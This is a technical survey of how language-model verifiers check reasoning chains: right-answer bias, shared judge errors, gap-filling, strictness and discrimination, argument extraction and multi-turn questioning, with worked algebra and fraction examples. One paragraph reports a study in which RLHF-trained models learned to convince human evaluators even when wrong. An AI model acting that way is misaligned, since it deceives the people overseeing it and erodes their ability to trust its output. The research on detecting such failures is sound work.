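An experimenter can test whether a right answer makes a verifier accept bad steps by keeping the flaw and changing whether the conclusion is true. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that concludes *n*² + *n* is even for every *n* because it is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. The conclusion is true. The same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, since it is prime for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, but *n* = 40 gives 41². A verifier that accepts the first argument and rejects the second is relying on the conclusion, since the reasoning is equally bad in both.

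Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, made this separation with automatic edits to 720 correct solutions. In one version they changed a single number midway and left the answer alone. In another they changed only the final answer. They also made a version with the wrong answer everywhere the right one had appeared, so that the chain seemed to support it. Each of three judges read every version three times, and the table shows how often a majority of its verdicts approved:

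| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number midway | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges had instructions to look for errors in the reasoning even if the answer was correct, but the wrong number midway made no measurable difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 also accepted a wrong answer more often when the rest of the chain agreed with it, although more of the chain was then wrong. R1-distill, a much smaller model, did not show this pattern and accepted most wrong answers anyway.

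Some of the midway edits may have been harmless. The later steps still used the original number, so a reader could take the edit for a typing error. The researchers did not check by hand whether anything depended on the edit.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (*An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, 2026) planted larger flaws in solutions with right answers. They removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but their rates of noticing the planted flaws ranged from 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5). When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model gave the right verdict at least 97.4% of the time. Some of the planted flaws are debatable, since a shuffled solution still contains every step it needs.

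The researchers then tested directly whether the right final answer was leading models to accept flawed solutions. They took flawed solutions that four openly available models had accepted, and replaced each model's internal activations for the right answer with those for an answer one higher. The verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, so the right answer was evidently helping these solutions to pass. This doesn't show that the models would otherwise have found the original flaw, because a final answer that is off by one is itself an error.

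### When the verifier makes the same mistake

A verifier can read every step carefully and still accept a false one because it believes it. An experimenter can test for this by asking the verifier about the disputed claim in a separate session, without showing it the chain. If shared belief is the cause, the verifier will mostly accept chains whose mistakes it also makes on its own, however the chains are written. A verifier can also accept a false claim because it doesn't know whether the claim is true. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of models that reach right answers by shortcuts, found that judges missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them.

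*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models graded one another's answers, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. As shared belief would predict, this happened because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Some of what earlier researchers described as a model's preference for its own work may therefore be agreement about the same errors. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes are becoming more alike.

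Adding judges to a panel helps less when they share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and every pair's errors have the same correlation *r*. For these ten judges, it gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the figure in the paper. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

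### When the verifier completes the argument

Every argument leaves out some steps, and filling in an obvious one is usually harmless. To isolate harmful gap-filling, an experimenter can use chains in which only a false premise would fill the gap, and ask the verifier about that premise separately. If the verifier rejects the premise that striking out a common digit leaves a fraction unchanged, but accepts a chain that simplifies a fraction by cancelling the sixes, it has failed to detect that the chain depends on a premise it rejects.

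In a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded that something was "controlled" from two facts about it, but never cited the rule that links those facts to the conclusion. The formal checker, which uses only what is written, rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, presumably because they supplied the rule themselves. This is one example, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

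In another example from Sun and colleagues, the problem says that Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The planted solution cites invented principles with grand names and declares that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The model explained that the student had correctly used the total, and it wrote out the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the solution never set up. The solution only asserts in words that 20 and its double make 60, without deriving this, though a lenient marker might give credit for it.

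Judges also accept solutions with larger gaps. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) removed 70% of the steps from the middle part of correct mathematical solutions, and three judges still gave them an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), four small judges accepted solutions with one deleted calculation 78% to 99% of the time. Madiraju points out that the judges were asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, so it is defensible to accept a solution when they could infer the missing step. The results therefore show that judges are insensitive to missing steps, but not that they accept unsound arguments at that rate.

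A judge may even fill in a conclusion that the response never reached. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined nine disputed grades for responses without a marked final answer. In eight of them, the judge, GPT-5.5, had the correct answer for comparison but still gave credit to a response that stopped partway through its reasoning.

### People and convincing errors

People who check claims with a model's help can also be misled by its explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers fact-checked claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. People relied too much on the model's explanations when they were wrong. The researchers concluded that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages a search retrieves.

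Training on human approval may make the problem worse. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people would rate highly, using a second model to predict the ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this kind of training on question answering and programming, and found that models learned from the imperfect reward to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. A comparison model, rewarded only for correct answers and programs, became more accurate, but human approval of its output rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, its explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. Training can therefore change how convincing a model is separately from how often it is right.

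Later studies point in a similar direction, though they are not replications. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer chatbot errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it or against it. Arguing against the theory did not consistently change average belief more than arguing for it, although it produced more of the large changes. The participants were being persuaded in conversation, which differs from checking a written argument.

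People did better than the reasoning models at judging solutions with a planted flaw and a right answer. The 195 people Sun and colleagues recruited gave the right verdict on 74.5% of these solutions, only 6.3 percentage points below their accuracy at solving problems. But they were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step, so filling gaps isn't unique to models. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the people saw only school-level problems while the models faced some harder ones.

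### Stricter is not always better

Making a lenient verifier stricter will lower false acceptance, but it may raise false rejection just as much. Taşaltı and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a solution only if the judge approved it in all three verdicts. For Qwen3.6, this lowered acceptance of chains with a wrong number midway from 98.2% to 81.0%, and of unedited chains from 97.8% to 81.2%, so the stricter rule was no better at finding the error.

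Mittal and Arike ran a cleaner comparison, in which judges said whether one step followed from the steps before it. They tested both the original steps, which people had marked as correct, and altered versions that did not follow. The last column uses their rates to calculate how well each judge told the two apart:

| Judge | Bad steps detected | Good steps wrongly flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
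| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most bad steps, but by this measure it was stricter than GPT-4.1 and no better at telling bad steps from good ones. When the judges had to look for an error anywhere in a chain, they flagged 88% to 94% of the altered chains but also 40% to 55% of the intact ones.

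A judge's accuracy can also rise because it has become stricter, even if it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Tu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the reasoning behind answers to factual questions, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Their figures imply that the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Accuracy still rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected more answers was right more often. Its *d′* did not improve (1.9 without the reasoning and 1.6 with it). Qwen3-8B became more lenient on the same questions, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 50% to 86%.

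Verifiers also differ in how they respond to instructions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 checked the same 300 solutions for shortcuts. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. The researchers found that GPT-5.2 treated rules meant to tighten the standard as permission to flag more. A prompt that corrects one model's leniency could therefore make another reject far too many sound chains, and only a test that includes sound chains would reveal the problem.

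## One-shot extraction of the reasoning's structure

In one-shot extraction, the verifier writes out the argument before checking it. Anyone can then compare this version with the original chain of reasoning and see what the verifier added, whereas a verifier that fills gaps while reading leaves no record of them. However, the check applies to the written version, which may differ from the original chain.

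An extraction can take several model calls, for example one to list the statements and another to link them. It still counts as one-shot because nobody questions a respondent.

### From a chain to a verdict

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SSR*, illustrate their method with a small algebra problem. Given that *x* + *y* = 13 and *xy* = 24, find the distance from the point (*x*, *y*) to the origin. Here is a sound five-step solution, written for this example:

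1. (*x* + *y*)² = 169.
2. 2*xy* = 48.
3. *x*² + *y*² = 169 − 48 = 121.
4. The distance from (*x*, *y*) to the origin is √(*x*² + *y*²).
5. So the distance is √121 = 11.

The verifier first splits the text into statements, each small enough to be true or false by itself. It marks the two equations in the problem as givens and the five lines as inferred claims. Then it links each claim to its support. Step 1 rests on the first given and step 2 on the second. Step 3 rests on steps 1 and 2. Step 4 rests on no earlier line, and step 5 rests on steps 3 and 4. Finally, the verifier adds the unstated premises, which are the identity (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*² for step 3 and Pythagoras' theorem for step 4.

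The result is a graph with an arrow from each supporting statement to the claim it supports. Steps 1 and 2 point to step 3, and steps 3 and 4 point to step 5, the answer.

The verifier checks whether each claim in the graph follows from the statements that point to it and whether the added premises are true. It accepts the chain if everything on a path to the answer passes and the last claim answers the question. Statements with no path to the answer don't affect the verdict, so the verifier can still accept a chain in which the model tries a wrong guess and abandons it.

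Suppose step 2 had given 2*xy* as 44. Step 3 would then give 125 and step 5 would give √125. Both would follow correctly from the lines they cite, but neither would have any support left. The table shows what happens when each step fails:

| Step that fails | Later steps that lose support | Other steps, unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
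| 5 | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

When one argument for a claim fails, the claim may still be true, and it is still supported if there is a second, independent argument for it. A plain list of links can't show whether there are two independent arguments, because it doesn't record whether two premises are both needed or either alone is enough.

### Five ways to write the structure down

The chain that cancels the sixes in 16/64 looks quite different in the five main formats:

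| Format | How the bad step might appear |
|---|---|
| Statement and evidence | Statement: "What remains is 1/4." Evidence: "Cancel the sixes." |
| Premise links | The last step rests on the two before it. |
| Argument graph | "Striking out a shared digit keeps the value" supports "16/64 = 1/4". |
| Question and answer | "What is left after cancelling the sixes?" "1/4." |
| Formal logic | For all digits *a*, *b*, *c*: (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*) = *a*/*c*. |

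Only the argument graph and the formal version put the false rule into words. The other three leave it for the checker to notice.

The best-documented use of *statement and evidence pairs* is LLMSR@XLLM25, a competition held in 2025. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and the winning entry. Each system received a logic question and a chain of thought written by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. It had to list the conditions in the question, extract every statement in the chain with its evidence, and decide whether the evidence supported the statement. Competitors had 24 labelled examples and could build their systems only on that same model. The REVEAL benchmark also labels individual steps, but it provides the steps, so systems don't have to extract them.

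*Argument graphs* include links that attack a claim as well as links that support it, so they suit text that weighs objections. Some versions also assign each inference to an argument scheme, a standard pattern such as an appeal to expert opinion, with its own list of questions to check. Recovering such graphs is hard. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) flattened debates between people into plain lists of arguments and asked four models, mostly from 2024, to restore the links. A link counted only if the model got both ends right and correctly labelled it as support or attack. Without a worked example, the average F1 was 0.31 on short online debates and 0.36 on scenes from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The best prompts with examples raised these to 0.71 and 0.59. Scores were lower on longer debates, with a best of 0.71 for 11 arguments and 0.56 for 39.

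Sanayei and colleagues also had the models rank the arguments by strength. For one model, they also shuffled the arguments without changing how they were related. Its rankings mostly got worse, so some of its apparent grasp of structure was probably reliance on order. That reliance could be a problem for reasoning chains that backtrack, though debates are only a rough guide to how models handle their own reasoning.

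Researchers call this kind of extraction "argumentation mining". *Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language models as judges. The procedure keeps only the best-supported rationale for each candidate answer, so the judge can't count votes or get lost in a long transcript. In these tests, plausible misinformation misled models on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, the models had some ability to tell good arguments from bad, but it was fragile under pressure. The test measures how well models choose between competing arguments, but even the best-supported rationale can contain a bad step.

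*Formal logic* makes a rule precise enough for a program to test. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, the rule in the table implies that 12/24 equals 1/4, so a solver can refute the rule. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Li, Wan and Sui, 2025) mentions RaLU, a system that matches parts of a chain to formal units and has an outside solver check them. But a translator could write down only "16/64 = 1/4", leaving out the cancelled sixes. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, would confirm this equation because it is true. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) adds that translating ordinary language into a formal one is difficult, and that the approach often assumes the solution is already known.

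Formal checkers, like the one that rejected the puzzle step in *LogicGraph*, also tend to reject reasoning with gaps. Such a rejection may catch a flaw or be a false rejection, depending on how much a chain is allowed to leave unstated.

### Checking a step with only its premises in view

Once each step is linked to its premises, a verifier can check it without reading the rest of the chain. Mukherjee and colleagues expected this to help because irrelevant text distracts models. They define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. Their procedure first has a model identify the premises of every step. It then checks each step separately for mathematical errors in the step alone and for consistency with its premises. Finally, it follows the links to find "accumulation errors", which are steps that are correct in themselves but rest on a wrong premise.

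The researchers tested this on mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 of these by hand and disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels.

Models found most of the premises. GPT-4o recovered 94% of them on the school-level GSM8K set and 90% on the harder MATH set, though 31% of the premises it named on MATH were not in the reference labels. Asking about every pair of steps separately required more model calls and lowered precision, because the models counted indirect dependencies as premises.

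The comparison that matters most is with a baseline in which the same model saw the whole chain so far and classified the next step. Average accuracy at classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8% for GPT-4o on GSM8K, and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. Llama 3.1 8B improved on GSM8K but fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH. These averages make the method look better at catching flawed chains than it probably is. The next table shows GPT-4o's accuracy by type of step, on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers:

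| Type of step | Whole chain shown | Premises named by GPT-4o | Reference premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Contains an error of its own | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.0% |
| Rests on an earlier error | 13.2% | 44.9% | 41.8% |

The largest gain is in finding steps that inherit an error, which the procedure does by following the links between steps. This hardly affects whether a chain is accepted or rejected, because a chain with an inherited error also contains the earlier error it came from.

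For steps with an error of their own, a rough calculation of *d′* from these rates gives GPT-4o 1.68 with the whole chain and 1.70 with its own premises, and Llama 3.1 70B 2.13 and 1.90. With their own premises, both models caught more errors but also flagged more correct steps, so most of the change looks like added strictness. With the reference premises, GPT-4o's *d′* rises to about 2.1. Better premise links might improve its judgement, although the sample is small and the models were sorting steps into three classes, which *d′* does not fully capture.

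The added strictness also lowered accuracy on the steps of solutions with right answers. On MATH, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 93.4% to 71.9%. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would pass a sound ten-step chain 87% of the time when given the whole chain and 43% of the time when given only the premises of each step. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true gap is probably smaller.

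The premise method also used more calls than the baseline. The baseline classified each step in one go, while the premise method identified the premises and then ran two checks. Some of the premise method's gain could come from the extra calls.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested errors that GPT-4o had planted in correct solutions and carried through to the later steps. When GPT-4o saw the whole chain, it classified these much more accurately (75.3%) than solutions that had gone wrong naturally (53.8%).

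Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) had earlier restricted human judges' view in the same way, which they called "factored evaluation". They built short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each argument was a tree, with the main claim at the top and layers of supporting claims beneath it. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps. The baseline evaluations, of depth zero, did no better than chance at telling true main claims from false ones. Evaluations one and two layers deep did better than chance across a range of settings, because participants found implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

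The organisation says only that the method distinguishes *some* valid arguments from invalid ones, and it lists methodological limits. As Owain Evans points out, the experiments used no machine learning, so they show how restricted context affects people, but the reasoning behind them also applies to models. A judge who sees only one step can't be swayed by a right answer or the polish of the whole argument, but also can't notice that two steps use a word in different senses or that the argument has moved to a different question.

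### Solving each step again

Socratic Self-Refine, Shi and colleagues' method, turns a finished chain of reasoning into a list of small questions, each paired with the chain's own answer. It takes all the questions from the chain in advance, unlike multi-turn questioning, where a reply can change the next question.

A model then solves each small question several times, given the original problem and the earlier steps. If it solves question *t* a total of *M* times, the confidence in the chain's answer *a*ₜ is the share of new answers that match it:

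*c*ₜ = (number of new answers equal to *a*ₜ) / *M*.

The method applies self-consistency to single steps. The researchers had a model score how well the answers agreed, because the answers were not always expressions that a program could compare. The method replaces the answer at the lowest-confidence step with the most common new one, then has the model revise the chain. If the chain had only one step, this would reduce to a vote on the final answer.

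The experiments measured the accuracy of final answers after revision, so they don't reveal how many flawed chains the method would accept. The main baseline was Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work as a whole. Results for GPT-5-mini appear below, with "plan review" meaning one extra round in which the model assesses and improves its overall approach:

| Method | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Small sudoku puzzles |
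|---|---|---|
| One chain, no revision | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| Self-Refine | 53.7% | 63.6% |
| Re-solving steps in every round | 55.7% | 93.6% |
| Self-Refine, re-solving steps only if it finds no error | 60.3% | 96.1% |
| The same, with plan review | 62.0% | 94.8% |

Re-solving alone helped greatly on sudoku but added only two points on the competition problems, less than the variation between repeated runs. The combined methods did better on the competition problems. With the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, a method in which several copies of the model debate each other outperformed all three versions on difficult MATH problems. On a very hard set of mathematics questions, GPT-5 scored 28.0% without revision, 26.6% with Self-Refine and 29.6% with the full method. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that checking in this much detail takes substantially more computation than ordinary revision.

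In their algebra problem, re-solving a step gives a useful warning of an error but doesn't correct it. The chain in their illustration writes *x*² − 13*x* + 24 = 0 and factors it as (*x* − 3)(*x* − 8) = 0, which is wrong because 3 and 8 add up to 11, not 13. Asked to factor it again, the model returns (*x* − 4)(*x* − 6), then (*x* − 8)(*x* − 3), and later (*x* − 2)(*x* − 12). These answers disagree, but a vote among them would still give a wrong answer, since the equation has no whole-number solutions. The sub-question wrongly assumes that a whole-number factorisation exists. The five-step solution above avoids this problem because it never finds *x* or *y*.

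Shi and colleagues distinguish between planning, which sets the questions, and execution, which answers them. Their basic version checks only execution, so they added the plan review. Without it, the bad step of cancelling the sixes would get full confidence, because the question "What is left after cancelling the sixes?" has the answer 1/4 every time.

### How extraction goes wrong

The worst error for false acceptance is a *silent repair*, such as recording "divide both numbers by 16" in place of the cancelled sixes. The checker then rightly approves what it sees. Suppose the flaw survives extraction in 80% of flawed chains. Suppose also that the checker accepts 15% of the graphs that still contain the flaw and 95% of those in which the extractor has repaired it. The false acceptance rate is then

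0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.31.

The repaired fifth of the chains accounts for 19 of the 31 points. A perfect checker would still accept nearly all of those chains.

One way to guard against an extractor inventing statements is to require exact copying. Xing and colleagues trained their extractor with rules that penalised any statement not taken from the original text. Unstated premises then need a separate field, so that readers can see what the extractor added.

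An extractor may also report support that isn't there. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the training data that GPT-4o generated for the team's entry. In a group of eight people, one knows three of the others, three know two, and four know one. The correct option is that some members may know others only from television or a briefing. The reason given in the reasoning chain is that levels of familiarity vary. The extraction uses the option as the statement, cites "varying familiarity levels" as evidence, and marks the pair as true.

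That conclusion follows from counting the acquaintances, not from varying familiarity. They add up to 3 + 6 + 4 = 13. If they were all mutual, each pair would be counted twice and the total would be even, so at least one person must know someone who doesn't know them. The chain and the extraction both reach the right option without this argument, and a checker trained on the example would learn to accept the link from varying familiarity to the conclusion.

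The extractor can miss links or invent them. If it drops the link from step 2 to step 3 in the algebra chain, a sound step will look unsupported. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B invented evidence, presented paraphrases of the conditions as reasoning, and mishandled negation. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an extra premise does no harm, because the checker still has everything it needs. This is true when checking a single step, but errors spread along links, so a false link from a faulty side remark to the answer could lead the verifier to reject a sound chain.

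Exploratory text creates a similar risk. A model working on the algebra problem might write, "Try 3 and 8. The product is 24 but the sum is 11, so no." If the extractor records "*x* = 3 and *y* = 8" as a claim, it treats a discarded guess as a commitment. The opposite mistake, treating a real commitment as exploration, can hide a flaw. The extractor therefore has to record whether each statement is asserted, only supposed, or later withdrawn.

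Reasoning can answer the wrong question even if its graph is perfect and every step is valid. If the algebra chain stopped at step 3 and gave 121 as the distance, every link up to that point would still hold. The LLMSR@XLLM25 training data has a more instructive example. Seven students each go to the UK or the US. Condition 2 is that if L goes to the UK, then both M and U go to the US, and condition 4 is that U and G go to different countries. The task is to find what must be true if G goes to the US. By condition 4, U goes to the UK. If L also went to the UK, condition 2 would require U to go to the US, so L must go to the US.

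The chain dismisses condition 2 early, on the grounds that L's destination is "not specified". It then correctly works out from condition 4 that U goes to the UK, but never returns to condition 2 and stops without choosing an answer. A verifier that only checked the step about U would find nothing wrong. A verifier also has to check that the final claim answers the question, and a list of unused conditions would help it find what the chain missed.

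The labels are unreliable here too. In the version Xing and colleagues print, the statement that condition 2 is not applicable is labelled "true". Another published version of the same example labels it "false", which is correct because condition 2 settles the question.

### Separating a bad graph from a bad check

A wrong verdict doesn't show whether the extractor or the checker was at fault, so each needs its own score. LLMSR@XLLM25 scored the stages in sequence. An extracted statement counted only if it closely matched the reference in wording and meaning, and evidence counted only if its statement did. The final "reasoning" score required a matching statement, matching evidence and the right label. The winning entry of Xing and colleagues shows how much these scores can diverge as a system develops:

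| Version of the system | Statements (F1) | Evidence (F1) | Reasoning (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 37.1 | 15.0 | 8.1 |
| Separate extraction stages | 46.8 | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| Extractor trained with rule-based rewards | 55.1 | 22.4 | 4.7 |
| New checker added | 55.1 | 22.4 | 17.1 |

Extraction improved with each of the first two changes, but the reasoning score fell. Judged by that score alone, the better extractor would have looked like a mistake. The new checker, which explains its judgement before giving it, then more than tripled the reasoning score on the same extractions. Xing and colleagues sampled its verdict 31 times for each pair, so extra computation may account for part of that gain.

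Better training data can help at both stages. Yuan and colleagues cut their generated examples from 1,940 to 1,346 by removing those that a separate scoring model rated poorly. The evidence score rose from 10.8 to 14.9 and the reasoning score from 5.2 to 9.0.

The scores of Li and colleagues, who came fifth, don't support their conclusion that the bottleneck was logical judgement and not extraction. They scored 33.0 for statements, 13.9 for evidence and 7.8 for reasoning. A verdict counts only if its statement and evidence match, so even a perfect checker could have raised the reasoning score only to about 14. Because the matching is strict, low extraction scores may also partly reflect harmless differences in wording. The test sets were small, and the same system scored 7.8 for reasoning on the first, which had 50 questions, and 11.6 on the second, so a gap of a few points between two teams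 means little.

A more direct way to find the source of an error is to replace one part of the system at a time. *A Multi Agent LLM Pipeline for Argument Mining on Legal Judgments*, a thesis, first tests each component on correct input, then runs the pipeline without penalising components for earlier mistakes, and finally scores the whole system from start to finish. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly replaced the premises a model had named with the reference ones. GPT-4o's overall accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K (79.8% with its own premises and 78.7% with the reference ones) but rose from 79.4% to 82.9% on MetaMathQA. Since 17% to 21% of its classifications were wrong even with the reference premises, most of the remaining errors seem to come from the check or from the reference labels.

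For verdicts on whole chains, an experimenter can make two swaps. One gives the model's checker a graph drawn by people, and the other has people check the model's graph. Suppose the full system wrongly accepts 30 of 100 flawed chains. These invented figures show how the two swaps would sort them:

| What corrects the verdict | Chains | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human graph | 8 | The extractor repaired or dropped the flaw. |
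| Only the human check | 12 | The graph contained the flaw, but the checker missed it. |
| Either one | 4 | The graph blurred the flaw, and a person could still see it. |
| Neither alone | 6 | The extractor repaired a flaw that the checker would have missed anyway. |

The last group is the easiest to overlook. If the extractor rewrites "cancel the sixes" as a division by 16, a person checking the graph will approve it. If the checker also believes that striking out a shared digit is allowed, it will approve even a graph that records the step accurately. Fixing only the extractor or only the checker would therefore still leave all six of these chains wrongly accepted.

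Correct verdicts need the same scrutiny, because a verifier can reach one through two errors. It may reject the 16/64 chain because the extractor invented a false premise elsewhere, while the invalid cancelling of the sixes goes undetected. To catch such cases, the experimenter can record whether the known flaw appears intact in the graph and whether the checker rejected the chain at that point. The share of graphs that keep the flaw intact measures how faithfully the extractor transcribes bad reasoning, independently of the checker. For sound chains, the matching measure is the share of graphs in which the extractor introduced a flaw.

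## Multi-turn questioning

An extractor that finds a gap in a chain of reasoning has to fill it or leave it open. A verifier that can question a respondent can instead ask for the missing step. The reply gives the verifier more information, but like the original reasoning, it may be fluent and still wrong.

### The questioning loop

Most versions of the method repeat a few steps:

1. The verifier picks a claim that it doubts and that the conclusion depends on.
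2. It asks the respondent a question about that claim.
3. It compares the reply with the chain, with earlier replies and with any outside evidence, such as a calculation or a reference work.
4. It accepts the chain, rejects it or asks another question, until it reaches a set limit.

The earlier argument claimed that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime because it is prime for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. The verifier asks why the pattern should continue. The respondent might reply that the expression is also prime for every *n* up to 20. This is true and creates no contradiction, but it gives more cases instead of a reason. The verifier then looks for a value at which the expression must have a factor, and asks about *n* = 41. All three terms are then multiples of 41, and their sum is 41 × 43. A verifier with questions fixed in advance might have asked about a few small numbers and found no counterexample,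 since the expression is prime for every *n* from 0 to 39.

The verifier has a limited number of turns, so it matters which claims it questions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a model to separate steps that contain an objectively checkable claim from plans, opinions and hedges, which leave little to verify. Sedoc and colleagues tell their verifier to challenge the weakest claim and leave obviously correct ones alone. If the verifier has already extracted the argument's structure, it can also skip any claim that has no path to the answer.

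The verifier also needs a rule for stopping. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a program has completed a task on a computer. It marks each of its checks as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The system returns a verdict of failure if any check is violated and success if all are satisfied. Otherwise it gathers more evidence, if its budget allows. The same rule suits reasoning chains, because a chain is flawed if any step it needs fails. Some claims may still be unresolved when the budget runs out, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand how to count them. Rejecting chains with unresolved claims lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

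### What different questions can reveal

The table shows five types of question about the chain that cancels the sixes in 16/64:

| Type | Example | What it can reveal | How the error can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "What does 'cancel' mean here?" | Which of two arguments the chain makes | The respondent chooses the sound reading. |
| Missing premise | "What rule allows this step?" | A false belief that the chain never states | The respondent cites a true rule that the chain did not use. |
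| New case | "Do the same with 12/24." | Whether the method works elsewhere | The method happens to work on the chosen case. |
| Counterexample | "Can striking out a shared digit ever change a fraction's value?" | Whether a general claim has exceptions | The respondent fails to think of one. |
| Recomputation | "Simplify 16/64 again." | A slip in the working | The answer was right, or the respondent repeats the mistake. |

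The wording of a question can determine whether it works. "Do you mean that you divided both numbers by 16?" supplies a sound argument that the respondent can simply agree with. An open question reveals less. A new case reveals even less, because the respondent can apply its method without being told which part is in doubt. Asking for a counterexample makes the questioner's suspicion obvious, but it tests the method more broadly than any single case.

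The question types also work well together. The verifier can first ask for the rule, then set a new case to check whether the respondent follows it. If the stated rule is to strike out any digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the respondent should turn 12/24 into 1/4. If it divides by a common factor instead and gets 1/2, it hasn't followed its own rule, and the verifier can ask why.

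Some argument graphs record argument schemes, which are standard patterns of argument. These schemes come with ready-made questions, called "critical questions", for checking less formal reasoning. An appeal to expert opinion, for example, raises the questions of whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) introduced about 5,000 hand-annotated questions and used them to test 11 language models. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on the same task. In that entry, a model generates questions from the pattern it finds in the text, and a second prompt selects the three most important, dropping redundant ones. Critical questions suit arguments whose premises make a conclusion plausible without proving it. For the 16/64 chain, asking the respondent to try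 another fraction is more direct.

### Who gives the answers

The respondent can be the model that wrote the chain, a fresh copy of that model with the chain pasted into its prompt, or a different model.

If the original model can still see its reasoning chain, its replies show whether it still supports what it wrote. Often it can't see the chain. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) that models that reason in a separate channel typically don't have that reasoning in their conversation history. When a verifier asks such a model why it took a step, it can only reconstruct a reason from its visible answer.

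A fresh copy of the model with the chain pasted in can see every step, and it has the same knowledge and false beliefs as the copy that wrote the chain. If it defends cancelling the sixes by stating a rule about shared digits, that is good evidence that the model accepts the false rule. But it reads the chain as a document, so if it says that "cancel" must mean dividing by a common factor, that is only an interpretation, and another copy might offer a different one.

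A different model's replies show only whether that model can defend the step, not what the author meant. A stronger model may find a proof the author never had, which would increase false acceptances, and a weaker one may fail to defend a sound step, which would increase false rejections. A different model is less likely to share the author's mistake, although Goel and colleagues found that the errors of different models overlap considerably.

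### Answers that repair the chain

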